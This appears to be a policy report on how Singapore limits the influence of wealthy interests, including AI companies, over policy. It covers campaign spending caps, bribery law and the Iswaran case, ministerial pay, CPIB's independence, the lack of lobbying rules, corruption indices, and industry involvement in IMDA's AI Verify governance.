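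FICA's donation rules also apply all year. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Provisions in the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act for Countering Foreign Interference*, the government can extend some of FICA's controls to people and groups outside party politics if their activities are directed towards a political end and officials judge that the public interest requires it. This gives officials wide discretion over any advocacy group, including one that favours stricter AI rules.

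### What the cap allows

The personal finance site DollarsAndSense (2025) lists the number of electors in each constituency. Tampines, which elects five members, had 147,904. At S$5 each, a team there may spend:

147,904 × S$5 = S$739,520

Each of the five candidates may spend a fifth of that, S$147,904. If a wealthy citizen gave the team S$5 million, the gift would be lawful, but the team still couldn't spend more than S$739,520 on the election, and neither could any rival team. That would leave S$4.26 million that the team couldn't spend on the election.

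At about S$1.30 to the US dollar, the team's allowance is worth roughly US$570,000. The super PAC Think Big spent about 14 times as much attacking Bores. A US House district has several times as many voters as Tampines, but even for a district with five times as many, Singapore's formula would allow each side less than US$3 million.

Singapore had about 2.75 million electors, so a party contesting every seat could spend about S$13.75 million (US$10.6 million). Greg Brockman's US$12.5 million gift to Leading the Future would have covered that with almost US$2 million left. The party could not move unused allowance from one constituency to another, which rules out the American tactic of concentrating a national fund on one race.

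These limits reduce how much a party needs a rich donor, though a large gift can still pay for offices, staff and other work that is not for a particular election. Free airtime reduces that need further. In 2025, every party with at least six candidates received two broadcasts on six television channels and 13 radio stations.

### The 2025 election

Candidates spent about S$13 million in the general election of May 2025, 42 per cent more than in 2020. Almost half went on posters, banners and other offline advertising, and about 16 per cent on online advertising, according to The Star's *S$13mil spent on Singapore GE2025 campaign* (2025). Rallies, which the pandemic had prevented in 2020, cost S$1.7 million and accounted for a good part of the increase.

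The People's Action Party (PAP), which governs Singapore, spent S$9.4 million, compared with S$3.6 million for all its opponents together. The party totals below come from Malay Mail (2025), and the last row is calculated from the count of 211 candidates in Stomp's *PAP leads GE2025 campaign spending with $9.4m* (2025).

| Party | Candidates | Spending | Average per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Action Party | 97 | S$9.4 million | S$97,000 |
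| Workers' Party | 26 | S$1.6 million | S$62,000 |
| Singapore Democratic Party | 11 | S$583,440 | S$53,000 |
| Eight other parties and two independents | 77 | about S$1.4 million | about S$18,000 |

The PAP won 87 of the 97 seats with 65.57 per cent of the vote (The Edge Singapore, 2025). Five of those seats were in Marine Parade-Braddell Heights, where it was unopposed. Its team there still spent S$388,756 (Malay Mail, 2025), two thirds of what the Singapore Democratic Party spent on its entire campaign.

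A common objection to low spending caps is that they protect incumbents. Ministers appear in the news without paying for it, and the government's own publicity is not a candidate's election expense. An unknown challenger may need to outspend a minister just to become equally well known, and the cap forbids it. The objection is especially strong where one party has been in power for as long as the PAP has.

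The 2025 figures don't suggest that the spending cap held the opposition back. The lowest limit for any candidate was S$111,115, in Kebun Baru, and even the Workers' Party averaged little more than half of that per candidate. The PAP used only about two thirds of what the law allowed. A higher cap would probably have widened the spending gap, because the PAP was the party best able to use it. Averages can hide candidates who came close to their limits, but most opposition parties were clearly short of money.

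The other rules may do more to protect the incumbent. Opposition parties can't make up for their lack of money with help from independent groups, because the authorisation rule that would stop an AI super PAC also stops a civic group from buying advertisements against the government. Disclosure may also deter their donors. A business that depends on government contracts might not want its name on an opposition candidate's return, which anyone can read online, but would have less reason to worry about being on a PAP candidate's. Since the law doesn't limit the size of gifts, a party that attracts wealthy citizens can also build an advantage between elections, when much of its spending falls outside the cap.

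## How does Singapore catch and punish officials who take favours?

A wealthy donor blocked by Singapore's spending cap could instead try to win over a minister with hospitality, presents or the promise of a job. Under Singapore law, an official who accepts something valuable from a person with business before him commits a crime even if he does nothing in return. In 2024 a judge sent a former transport minister to prison for a year, mostly for offences of this type. Such gifts are harder to detect than to punish. The minister had been taking them for more than seven years before investigators came across one by chance.

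### Bribery law

The main statute is the *Prevention of Corruption Act 1960* (Singapore Statutes Online). Its two general offences cover both the person who pays a bribe and the person who takes it, in private business as well as in government (The Legal 500, *Snapshot*). One of them concerns bribes to an "agent", which means anyone who works for or acts for somebody else, such as a civil servant or a company's purchasing manager. Even small sums can lead to charges. In September 2026 prosecutors charged three men, including an assistant vice-president at the security company Certis CISCO, in a case involving an alleged bribe of S$2,000 to S$3,000 (Tan, 2026, *Certis CISCO Security assistant vice-president among 3 men charged with corruption offences*).

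Each offence carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to S$100,000, and the maximum prison term rises to seven years if the bribe concerns a government contract. A separate section covers bribes to members of parliament. Bribes can be gifts, loans or offices as well as money, according to *Prevention Of Corruption Act*, a summary by the Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau (CPIB), Singapore's only anti-corruption agency. An AI company that offered a minister a board seat in return for dropping a safety test would therefore commit a crime, and so would the minister if he agreed.

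The Act makes corruption easier to prove. Prosecutors normally have to show that a payment had a corrupt purpose. But if a government employee receives a payment from someone who has, or wants, dealings with the government, the court must presume under section 8 that it was corrupt unless the employee proves otherwise. Under section 24, a court can treat wealth that the accused cannot explain as support for other evidence that he took bribes. The Act also applies to Singapore citizens abroad, and a court that convicts someone of taking a bribe must order him to pay a penalty equal to its value, according to UNEP's *Prevention of Corruption Act*.

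A second statute, which also covers drug trafficking, lets courts confiscate the proceeds of corruption. After a conviction, the court presumes that any property out of proportion to the offender's known income came from crime unless he can account for it. Unexplained wealth is not itself a crime, so courts cannot confiscate it until the official has been convicted of an offence.

Public servants must also declare conflicts of interest, investments, property and any gifts offered because of their work, according to CPIB's *Singapore's Corruption Control Framework*. The duty extends to property that their spouses and dependent children own, and officials who breach it can lose their jobs. Ministers declare their assets and outside income to the Prime Minister in confidence, so nobody outside government can compare a minister's declaration with how he lives.

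### The agency and the Prime Minister

The Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau (CPIB), set up in 1952 under British rule, investigates suspected corruption and passes its findings to the Attorney-General's Chambers. No case goes to court without the Public Prosecutor's consent. The government can also punish companies without a trial. In a 2009 speech, the law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the government bars companies that take part in bribery from public contracts for several years, names their senior officers, and refuses contracts to any other company in which those officers are involved (Shanmugam, 2009, *Speech by Law Minister K Shanmugam at SIIA Conference*).

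The agency reports directly to the Prime Minister, which prevents other ministers from interfering but would let a Prime Minister protect a colleague. To guard against this, Article 22G of the constitution lets the Director of CPIB continue an investigation with the President's agreement if the Prime Minister refuses to allow it. *Constitutional Reference No 1 of 1995* (1995), a court opinion on the President's powers, traces this safeguard to a 1990 government White Paper, which proposed it for investigations of ministers. The President also appoints the Director and may reject the Cabinet's choice.

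### The Iswaran case

S. Iswaran entered parliament in 1997, held ministerial posts from 2006 and chaired the committee that oversaw Singapore's Formula 1 race. *Public Prosecutor v S Iswaran* (Hoong, 2024), the High Court judgment, describes what he received from two businessmen between November 2015 and December 2022.

Ong Beng Seng, a billionaire hotelier, owned most of Singapore GP, the company that promoted the race under contracts with the government's tourism board. He gave Iswaran benefits worth about S$384,000, mainly race tickets but also seats at West End shows and English football matches. In September 2017 Iswaran asked for ten tickets to a hospitality suite, worth S$42,265 in total, and gave them to family, friends and others. In December 2022 Ong took him to Qatar on a private jet, paid for his hotel and flew him home in business class.

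Lum Kok Seng ran a construction group with a S$325 million contract to rebuild part of a railway station. Iswaran became transport minister in 2021, five years after the government signed the contract. Lum gave him whisky, wine, golf clubs and a folding bicycle, worth about S$19,000 in total. Iswaran did not declare the gifts that the judgment examines in detail.

In May 2023, CPIB came across the passenger list for the flight to Qatar while investigating associates of Ong over a separate matter. After Ong told him that the agency had seized the list, Iswaran asked Ong to have Singapore GP bill him for the trip, and then paid S$5,700 for the flight home. Prosecutors charged him with obstructing justice because the payment created a record that made the trip look less like a gift.

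Iswaran faced 35 charges. Two, covering benefits from Ong, were originally brought under the Prevention of Corruption Act and alleged that he had taken the benefits as an inducement to advance Ong's business interests. One also mentioned a proposed contract for a virtual ABBA concert. Shortly before the trial was due, prosecutors replaced both with charges under section 165 of the Penal Code. They said that proving corruption would have been risky because both men had an interest in denying it. Iswaran then pleaded guilty to four charges under section 165 and the obstruction charge, and admitted the other 30, which the judge took into account in sentencing.

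Section 165 forbids a public servant to accept a "valuable thing", free or for too little, from someone he knows to be involved in business connected with his official duties. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, compared with seven for a bribe over a government contract. Prosecutors need not prove that he did anything for the giver or had a corrupt intent. The rule comes from a clause that Thomas Macaulay's law commission drafted for India in 1837. That clause applied only to judges and exempted ordinary refreshments, but the version Singapore inherited covers all public servants and has no such exemption. The judge, Vincent Hoong, limited "valuable thing" to items of considerable monetary worth, which presumably excludes a cup of coffee.

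Neither side could cite an earlier reported sentence under section 165. Iswaran's lawyers asked for eight weeks in prison, saying that the gifts came from friends, that nobody lost money and that he hadn't known he was breaking the law. Prosecutors asked for six to seven months. They accepted that nothing suggested the race contracts had been unfavourable to the government, and that Iswaran had not intervened in the station contract. Hoong sentenced him to twelve months in prison.

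| What Iswaran did | Prosecutors sought | Defence sought | Judge imposed | Added to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took ten race tickets (S$42,265) | 4 months | 5 weeks | 6 months | Yes |
| Took the Qatar trip (S$20,848) | 3 months | 3 weeks | 3 months and 3 weeks | No |
| Paid for the flight to mislead investigators | 2 months | 1 week | 4 months | Yes |
| Took 14 bottles of whisky and wine (S$3,256) | 1 month | 2 weeks | 2 months | Yes |
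| Took a bicycle (S$7,908) | 1 month | 2 weeks | 3 months | No |

Hoong held that prison should generally be the starting point when an official accepts a valuable gift from someone he knows has an interest in business connected with his work. He treated the public's perception that a minister is under a businessman's influence as a harm in itself, so it didn't matter that the contracts were fair. High office made the offence worse, since a minister has more influence and sets an example for other officials. Hoong gave no reduction for long public service. The prison authorities moved Iswaran to home detention in February 2025, four months into the sentence.

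This reasoning resembles Thompson's account of institutional corruption, but Singapore is far more relaxed than Thompson about political benefits, his main concern. A minister can go to prison for accepting a bicycle from a contractor, while the same contractor, if he is a citizen, may give the minister's party millions of dollars. Section 165 covers things an official obtains "for any other person", which, read literally, might include his party, but the judge did not have to consider donations. A donation offered to induce an official decision is still a bribe.

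Jobs that officials take after leaving office are also hard to prosecute under section 165, because a salary is payment for work. Unless the company pays far more than the work is worth, prosecutors would have to use the bribery offences and link the job to something the official did.

### What happened to the givers

Section 165 punishes the official, so prosecutors can charge the giver only with abetting the offence. They charged Ong with that and with abetting the obstruction of justice. On 4 August 2025 he pleaded guilty to the obstruction charge, and the court took the other charge into account in sentencing. The Attorney-General's Chambers' *Ong Beng Seng Pleads Guilty To Abetting The Obstruction Of Justice* (2025) says that eight weeks in prison would ordinarily have been appropriate. But Ong was 79 and had advanced multiple myeloma, an incurable cancer that had weakened his immune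 system, and prosecutors did not oppose a fine.

On 15 August the judge fined him S$30,000, the most the State Courts could impose, instead of jailing him, because prison would have put his life at greater risk, according to Iau in *Singapore's Iswaran gifts scandal*. Prosecutors decided not to charge Lum.

The medical evidence was undisputed, so Ong's sentence isn't good evidence that Singapore is lenient towards rich businessmen. But even the eight weeks would have been less than a sixth of Iswaran's term, and the fine was smaller than the value of the ten race tickets. Criminal penalties of this size would hardly worry an AI billionaire. A ban on government contracts might worry one, as would a prison sentence if the giver were in better health.

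### The same facts under American law

The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has narrowed federal corruption law. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it unanimously overturned the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia. He and his wife had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event at the governor's mansion. The Court held that setting up a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an "official act". To be guilty of bribery, an official must make a decision or take action on a specific government matter, agree to do so, or press another official to do so.

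In *Snyder v. United States* (2024), a mayor in Indiana had received $13,000 from a truck dealer after his city bought about $1.1 million worth of rubbish trucks from it. The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the federal law against bribing state and local officials does not cover a reward given after an official's decision, unless the two sides had agreed on it beforehand.

If Iswaran had been a member of the US Cabinet, *McDonnell* would not have ruled out a bribery charge over the Formula 1 race, because a government contract is plainly an official act. But American prosecutors would have had to prove that he took the tickets in exchange for his help with the contract, and Singapore's prosecutors abandoned much the same allegation. *Snyder* would not have protected him, because a different statute bans rewards to federal officials, including those that arrive after the decision,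 though it requires a link between the gift and a particular official act. The whisky and the bicycle would have been even harder to prosecute, since the government had signed the station contract before Iswaran took charge of transport and he did nothing to it afterwards.

Ethics rules forbid US Cabinet members to accept most gifts from people who do business with their departments, but the usual penalties are disciplinary. An official who deliberately left such gifts off his financial disclosure form could face a criminal charge for the false statement, and one who paid for a flight in order to mislead investigators could face an obstruction charge. Under *Snyder*, a state governor also could not be charged under the main federal bribery statute for state officials over rewards that nobody had agreed in advance, which are left to state law.

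The main difference is that prosecutors in Singapore don't need to prove an exchange. They need only show that the official received the gift and knew about the giver's business interest, which they can do with invoices, messages and contracts. Proving an exchange usually depends on showing what two people privately understood.

The American justices were cautious because they feared that a broad law would criminalise officials who help constituents after accepting a campaign contribution, or who receive a small present for good work, and that prosecutors would then choose whom to pursue. Section 165 gives prosecutors the same choice. That is a bigger worry in a country with one dominant party, although the minister who went to prison belonged to that party.

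### Paying ministers not to be tempted

Singapore also tries to make favours less attractive by paying officials well. In his 2009 speech, Shanmugam said that high pay attracts the best people and reduces temptation, and that well-paid officials have no excuse for corruption. Ministers receive what the government calls a clean wage, with no hidden perks and no pension.

The government ties ministers' salaries to what the country's top earners make. It takes the 1,000 Singapore citizens with the highest incomes, finds the median, and subtracts 40 per cent to reflect the sacrifice that public service should involve. In 2026 that median was slightly above S$3 million, according to Chan (2026), in *Ministerial Statement by Coordinating Minister for Public Services, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, so the benchmark for a minister on the lowest grade is:

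S$3 million × 0.6 = S$1.8 million

The previous reference salary for ministers, S$1.1 million, had stood for 15 years. The government accepted the new one in September 2026 on the advice of an independent committee, but did not raise ministers' pay to that level at once. Sitting ministers received up to 9 per cent more from 15 October, which brings a minister on the old reference salary to about S$1.2 million (US$920,000), according to the Public Service Division's *Building a strong team for Singapore* (2026). About 35 per cent of the reference salary depends on the minister's performance and on national results, such as unemployment and the growth of lower incomes. The Prime Minister's salary rises from S$2.2 million to S$3.6 million, and he has promised to donate the increase for five years (Chin, *Changes to salaries of political appointment holders and MPs explained*, 2026).

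Prime Minister Lawrence Wong defended the ministerial pay rise mainly as a way to recruit ministers. In *PM Lawrence Wong on Government's Response* (Wong, 2026), he told Parliament that some senior civil servants earn more than ministers, and that he had approached several chief executives before the last election but persuaded none to join. None had said pay was the reason. Three opposition parties replied that pay should not be the main motive for public service, according to CNA's *Opposition parties criticise ministerial pay hike* (2026).

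Research only partly supports the temptation argument. *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 2001) found that poorer countries with better-paid civil servants tended to have less corruption, but that eliminating it through pay alone would take enormous increases. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) studied public hospitals in Buenos Aires, where prices for basic supplies fell by 15 per cent when auditing began. Higher wages for purchasing officers made a difference only later, when auditing had eased but not stopped.

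Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, partly to discourage them from demanding bribes on the roads. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2015) compared the bribes truck drivers paid in Ghana and neighbouring countries, and found that Ghanaian police tried harder to collect bribes after the rise and took more money. There is somewhat better evidence that higher pay attracts better candidates. In *Motivating Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2009) found that Brazilian towns with higher pay for councillors attracted better-educated candidates, and their councillors got more done.

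None of these studies covered officials paid nearly as much as a Singaporean minister, so they are weak evidence on whether S$1.8 million deters corruption better than S$1.1 million would. Iswaran's gifts came to about S$57,000 a year, roughly 5 per cent of the old reference salary, and he could have afforded items such as the whisky himself. Much of what Ong offered was access to exclusive events and the company of a rich friend, and a higher salary does not make those less appealing. Singapore also could not outbid an AI company that wanted to hire a minister, since Chan puts the pay of some local chief executives at S$6 million to S$7 million a year.

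An AI boom that raised the incomes of Singapore's top 1,000 earners would also raise the benchmark for ministers' pay. So far, though, the benchmark has grown more slowly than the median worker's income, at about 3.6 per cent a year since 2011 compared with about 4.3 per cent.

### How much the agency finds

CPIB received 160 reports of corruption in 2025, down from 177 the year before, and opened 68 new cases, according to CPIB's *Effective Enforcement and Collective Action Key to Keeping Singapore Corruption Free*. More than a third of the reports were anonymous. Only one of the new cases counted as a public-sector case, and in 22 of them public employees had turned down bribes. Courts dealt with 90 people CPIB had investigated. Of these, 84 worked in the private sector, and the other six were public employees from two schools, the armed forces, the prison service, the civil defence force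 and the environment agency.

The conviction rate was 100 per cent, or 91 per cent if it includes cases that prosecutors withdrew after charging someone. CPIB says it will publish only the second figure from now on, which it considers more accurate. Neither figure shows how much corruption the agency misses, since prosecutors bring only the cases they expect to win. Singapore's rank of third among 182 countries in Transparency International's index supports the view that there is little to find, but the index measures the perceptions of experts and business people, who did not know about Iswaran before 2023.

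A second episode suggests that the rules requiring officials to declare their property can miss purchases that warrant review. In September 2026 an academic paper by outside researchers raised concerns about civil servants who had bought property near planned railway stations. This prompted the government to review the purchases of 191 officers and refer eight to the police (Ng, 2026, *Property purchases scrutiny*). A few days later, the newspaper editor Han Fook Kwang stressed that the checks had not yet uncovered anything illegal (Han, 2026, *Rules preventing public servants' misuse of confidential information must be stricter*).

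### Is the agency independent enough?

Critics object that CPIB answers to the leader of the party whose ministers it may have to investigate. After Iswaran's arrest in July 2023, opposition MPs asked whether the agency needs the Prime Minister's agreement to open an investigation, and whether any Prime Minister had ever refused (Leader of the Opposition, *Processes Related to Investigations into Political Office Holders and Civil Servants*, 2023).

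The government says CPIB can act without interference because it reports only to the Prime Minister. It can point to cases in which Prime Ministers did not protect their colleagues. Lee Hsien Loong agreed to the Iswaran investigation the day after CPIB's Director asked him. In 1986 his father, Lee Kuan Yew, refused to see Teh Cheang Wan, the minister for national development, while CPIB investigated an allegation that Teh had taken S$1 million in bribes. Teh took his own life before the case reached court.

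These cases show that two Prime Ministers chose to let investigations continue, but not that a Prime Minister could not have stopped them. The President's power is only a partial safeguard, because it helps only if the Director wants to go ahead against the Prime Minister's wishes, and there is no public record of a Director having used it. All three presidents elected since 2011 were former PAP politicians. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on the character of a few people, and the same is true of any country's attempt to copy the agency.

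The critics' best example is Keppel Offshore & Marine, a Singaporean oil-rig builder. Between 2001 and 2014 it paid about US$55 million in bribes to win contracts in Brazil. Intermediaries passed the money to officials of Brazil's state oil company and to the party that governed the country for most of that time. In December 2017 Keppel agreed to pay US$422 million to settle the case with the United States, Brazil and Singapore, and a quarter of that was Singapore's share. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, was the largest shareholder in Keppel's parent company.

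In January 2023 CPIB gave six former senior managers "stern warnings" instead of prosecuting them, and did not name them. A stern warning is not a conviction and carries no penalty. The Prevention of Corruption Act applies to Singaporeans who pay bribes abroad, so opposition MPs asked why nobody had been prosecuted. CPIB replied that many documents and key witnesses were abroad, and that the witnesses could not be forced to testify in Singapore. Indranee Rajah, a minister in the Prime Minister's Office, told Parliament that the evidence was not strong enough to prosecute.

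That explanation is plausible, because a court needs witnesses to establish what a document means and who approved it. Section 165 would not have helped, since it covers only public servants in Singapore. American prosecutors did secure one conviction. Jeffrey Chow, a US citizen and former Keppel lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to break the US law against bribing foreign officials. Because he pleaded guilty, prosecutors did not have to bring witnesses to a trial, which Singapore said it could not do.

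## How do companies influence policy in Singapore without breaking the law?

A company that wants a policy changed in Singapore has little reason to bribe anyone, because it can lawfully ask officials to change it. No Singapore statute defines lobbying. Lobbyists do not have to register, and neither companies nor officials have to disclose their contacts with each other. In Lexology Getting The Deal Through's *Government Relations 2020* (2020), a guide to lobbying law in 19 jurisdictions, two lawyers at the Singapore firm WongPartnership answered five of the guide's standard questions by saying that there are "no lobbying rules and regulations in Singapore".

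The position appears to be the same at the end of 2026. FICA replaced the donations Act that the lawyers described but did not create a register of lobbyists. In 2024 an opposition MP complained in Parliament of an "absence of formal regulation", and the minister who replied did not dispute it. Parliament does not seem to have passed a lobbying law since then.

### Party rules in place of a law

The closest substitute is the Rules of Prudence, a letter the Prime Minister sends to the PAP's MPs after every general election. In the latest version, *Letter from PM Lawrence Wong to PAP MPs on Rules of Prudence*, Wong (2025) warned that a few people would try to win MPs over with festive hampers, dinners, concert tickets and personal favours. MPs must not lobby a ministry for changes that are "not grounded on public interest", or approach officials to advance the business of friends, clients,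 employers or financiers. They must not use parliamentary questions to lobby for their own companies. They must declare most gifts and pay the government the assessed value of any they want to keep.

MPs in Singapore work part-time, and many have other jobs. The letter also allows them to sit on company boards if they keep the two roles separate, and the party does not vet the appointments. An MP who works for a company or an industry association may speak for it in public, as long as he makes clear that he is not speaking as an MP. Once a year, each MP must tell the Prime Minister about his directorships, pay and retainers, and whether his job involves contacting officials for employers or clients. These disclosures are confidential, so voters cannot check them.

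According to the WongPartnership lawyers' summary, the 2015 letter was stricter and barred PAP MPs from lobbying ministries for anyone except constituents and grassroots activists. Under the 2025 wording, MPs have to judge for themselves whether a request serves the public interest, and most companies can argue that theirs does.

These are a party's instructions to its own members and do not bind the opposition or companies. Breaking them is not in itself a crime, so CPIB would have nothing to investigate.

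Several statutes affect lobbying indirectly, mostly by restricting foreigners who campaign in public. The police may refuse a permit for a political assembly that involves foreigners, and a newspaper needs a minister's approval to take foreign money. These laws would make it hard for a foreign AI company to campaign openly against a compulsory safety test, but would not stop it from making the same case privately to the ministry.

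### The exchange of February 2024

In early February 2024, five MPs asked whether the government's integrity rules were adequate in view of the Iswaran case. Chan (2024) replied for the government in *Upholding the Integrity of Singapore's System of Governance*. On 28 February, He Ting Ru, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, asked what prevented Singapore from passing a law on lobbying. The Leader of the Opposition's *Conflict of Interest Update* (2024) reproduces the exchange.

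She argued that as Singapore grew as a financial centre, it would attract more money, whose owners might protect their interests by lobbying, putting serving MPs on their boards, or hiring former MPs and senior officials as advisers. She accepted that lobbying happens in every system, but worried about groups with less money and access. Her proposed law would create public registers of lobbyists, of their contacts with ministers, MPs and very senior officials, and of MPs' board memberships. She conceded that the law would not be foolproof.

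Chan Chun Sing, then education minister and in charge of the public service, answered by citing Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. He said Singapore had ranked between third and fifth in the world for five years, while countries with more elaborate rules ranked much lower, with Britain somewhere between 11th and 20th. New rules, he argued, might therefore address problems Singapore did not have, and might have unintended consequences. He said that choosing good people, colleagues who watched out for one another, and layers of internal and external checks had kept the system "relatively corruption-free, lobby-free". He also raised privacy, asking why disclosure should cover ministers but not MPs and civil service directors.

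The ranks Chan cited were correct. The Online Citizen's *Singapore ranked third least corrupt globally for second year in a row* (2026) lists Singapore as fourth in 2019 and 2021, third in 2020, and fifth in 2022 and 2023. But He had asked about lobbying, and Chan's figures were about corruption. They show that a country can have little bribery without a lobbying law, but such a law could still be useful because its purpose is to expose legal contacts. Britain's lower rank is not evidence against lobbying rules either, since a country may well adopt them because it already has a problem.

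His question about the size of the problem was fair, but a government that keeps no record of lobbying cannot answer it. Privacy is some reason not to publish officials' assets, which another MP, Louis Chua, had asked about in the same debate, but it is a much weaker reason not to publish a list of the companies a minister met during office hours.

Chan's term "lobby-free" is hard to accept literally. According to *New laws, robust debates and honest dialogues. Here is why Parliament matters*, an article on the ruling party's website, Petir, Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Bill in January 2025 after "years of lobbying by tripartite partners", meaning employers, unions and the government. Chan may have meant that Singapore has nothing like Washington's industry of paid lobbyists. That is plausible, though Singapore has no register that would show how many lobbyists work there.

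Two years later, He Ting Ru asked for a different kind of register, a central public record of how ministers use their statutory powers, including those under FICA. Chan replied that the government would consider publishing more data, according to The Online Citizen's *He Ting Ru proposes central registry for ministerial powers* (2026). The register would show what a minister had decided but not who had asked for the decision.

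### What a score of 84 means

Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index rates how corrupt a country's public sector seems to experts and business people, from 0 for highly corrupt to 100 for very clean. Each score combines at least three of 13 outside surveys and assessments, according to the organization's *The ABCs of the CPI*. Singapore scored 84 in the 2025 edition, ahead of Canada (75), Britain (70) and the United States (64), all of which have lobbying registers.

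The official list of what the index covers includes "state capture by narrow vested interests", which sounds close to He's concern. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025*, which describes the 13 sources and their questions, shows that only two of them ask about state capture by name. These are the African Development Bank, which rates African countries, and the World Bank, in an assessment of countries poor enough to qualify for its cheapest loans. Singapore's score of 84 does not reflect either source's answer to that question because neither rates Singapore.

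The sources available for Singapore mainly cover bribery and theft. A Swiss business school asks executives whether bribery and corruption "exist or do not exist". The World Economic Forum asks them how often firms make undocumented payments to win contracts or favourable court rulings. The PRS Group, a risk consultancy, comes closest to covering lawful influence, because its analysts consider "suspiciously close ties between politics and business" along with patronage and secret party funding, but it is only one of several sources. Surveying executives is also a poor way to detect lawful influence, since a firm that a ministry regularly consults has no reason to call the arrangement corrupt.

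Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index leaves out bribes paid abroad, so the US$55 million that Keppel paid in Brazil did not count against Singapore. Singapore's score also barely changed after the Iswaran case, going from 83 in 2022, the year before his arrest, to 84 in 2024, when he went to prison. Transparency International warns that changes this small are usually not significant, and some of the experts whose ratings feed the index may have given Singapore credit for prosecuting a minister.

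CPIB's other evidence adds less than it seems to. CPIB reports that Singapore came second of 143 countries for absence of corruption in the World Justice Project's 2025 index, and had the best score in a survey of executives by the Political and Economic Risk Consultancy. The index and the executive survey are both among the 13 sources, so they partly repeat the same result. In a survey of 1,000 residents that CPIB commissioned, 98 per cent rated the corruption situation as good or better.

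This evidence supports the claim that Singapore's officials rarely take bribes, and the small number of public-sector prosecutions suggests the same, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whose advice ministers follow. The book chapter *Corruption rankings* makes the broader criticism that rankings of states direct attention to public servants and away from companies.

### A ranking that points the other way

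Singapore ranked fourth-worst of 43 countries on *The Economist*'s 2023 crony-capitalism index, after Russia, the Czech Republic and Malaysia. It was third-worst in 2021. The index measures billionaire wealth relative to GDP, counting only industries where profits tend to depend on government decisions or limited competition, such as banking, property and natural resources.

In 2016 the magazine wrote that anyone who tried to bribe a Singaporean official would probably be arrested, in a passage reprinted in Democracy Digest's *Russia tops crony capitalism index*. It attributed Singapore's poor score to property and banking families and to the country's role as a hub for its neighbours. Foreign fortunes have since become more important. Singapore had 33 family offices managing Chinese wealth in 2019 and perhaps 750 by the end of 2022, according to Quartz's *Russia and India among top crony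 capitalist countries*.

In *What to make of Singapore's high "crony capitalism" ranking*, the economist Linda Lim (2023) calls the index both too broad and too narrow. It treats whole industries as suspect regardless of how anyone won a licence or contract, so a high rank does not prove favouritism. It also leaves out fortunes below a billion dollars and the movement of people between government and business. Because it counts only billionaires' wealth, it misses state-owned companies, which matter more in Singapore than in most rich countries. Singapore can therefore rank third cleanest and fourth most "crony" without contradiction, but neither rank measures how well a company can get its views heard by government.

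### How business is heard

Much of the contact between business and government takes place in official bodies. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian lists several in *Addressing Foreign Interference in Singapore* (2021). Foreign firms have representatives on the National Wages Council, which advises on pay, and in the national employers' federation. Chambers of commerce and industry associations lobby legally for local and foreign members. For some bills, Parliament appoints a select committee and invites written submissions. People who respond must normally name the organisation they represent.

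State-linked companies have closer ties to the government. Temasek, the state investment company, owns large stakes in some of the biggest firms, and Lim points out that current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers serve as managers or directors of such companies. An executive who used to run a ministry may not need to lobby it formally, because he knows the people there and how they think.

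Foreign companies have a different advantage because Singapore wants their investment. Lim notes that it attracts multinationals with generous tax breaks and other incentives. A firm deciding where to put its regional headquarters can tell officials which regulations stand in the way. In Rice Media's *The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Bill*, Chong considers this an ordinary kind of foreign influence and little cause for worry if the country regulates it well. He adds that his students are surprised to learn that lobbying happens in Singapore.

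Chong is more concerned about senior individuals. Singapore concentrates authority in a few people so that it can decide quickly, which means a company or foreign government would need to persuade only a few of them. FICA focuses on online campaigns, donations and election meddling, and Chong thinks it does too little about top officials, who could be rewarded later with a job. He proposed that senior officials publicly report any lobbying they take part in. Chong was writing about hostile foreign states, but an AI company could exploit the same weakness just as well.

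### How Singapore wrote its AI rules

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) leads on AI governance and is responsible for both regulating the digital economy and helping it grow. It involved companies in its AI governance work from the start and published many of their names. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), Microsoft's copy of the official announcement, describes the main steps up to 2023.

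| Step | Companies named | Their part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify toolkit, released for a pilot in May 2022 | Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Standard Chartered, Singapore Airlines and others | IMDA consulted them while developing it |
| International pilot, from May 2022 | More than 50, including Dell, Hitachi, IBM and UBS | Expressed interest in the toolkit |
| AI Verify Foundation, June 2023 | Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce | Set its direction together with IMDA |
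| Discussion paper on generative AI, June 2023 | Aicadium | Wrote it together with IMDA |

AI Verify is a set of software tests and checklists based on 11 principles, such as safety, fairness and human oversight. A company runs it on its own systems, receives a report and may share it. The software tests covered only fairness, explainability and robustness, but the company also used a checklist to review its own procedures against all 11 principles. At its launch the toolkit could test common models that classify things or predict numbers, but not chatbots. IMDA says that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe.

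The company in the first section faced a compulsory outside test before every release. With AI Verify, a company decides whether to take the test and runs it itself, and nothing in the toolkit stops it from releasing a product that does badly.

The AI Verify Foundation, which now develops the toolkit, is a non-profit wholly owned by IMDA, according to its *About the Foundation*. Its premier members set its strategy. The original seven were IMDA, Aicadium (an AI company that Temasek set up) and five American companies, including IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Under its charter, two thirds of the premier members' representatives must approve an amendment. If each of the original seven had one representative, the five American companies had just enough votes to pass one by themselves. IMDA, as the owner, could presumably still overrule them, and the foundation has no power to make law.

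The discussion paper covered policy more directly. One of its two authors was a company that sells AI products. The paper identified six risks of generative AI, including disinformation and the difficulty of aligning AI with human values. It argued that testing tools had to be ready before regulation could work, that governments should first see whether existing laws were enough, and that strict rules on open-source models could hold back innovation. It also stated that Singapore did not intend to introduce general AI regulation at that time.

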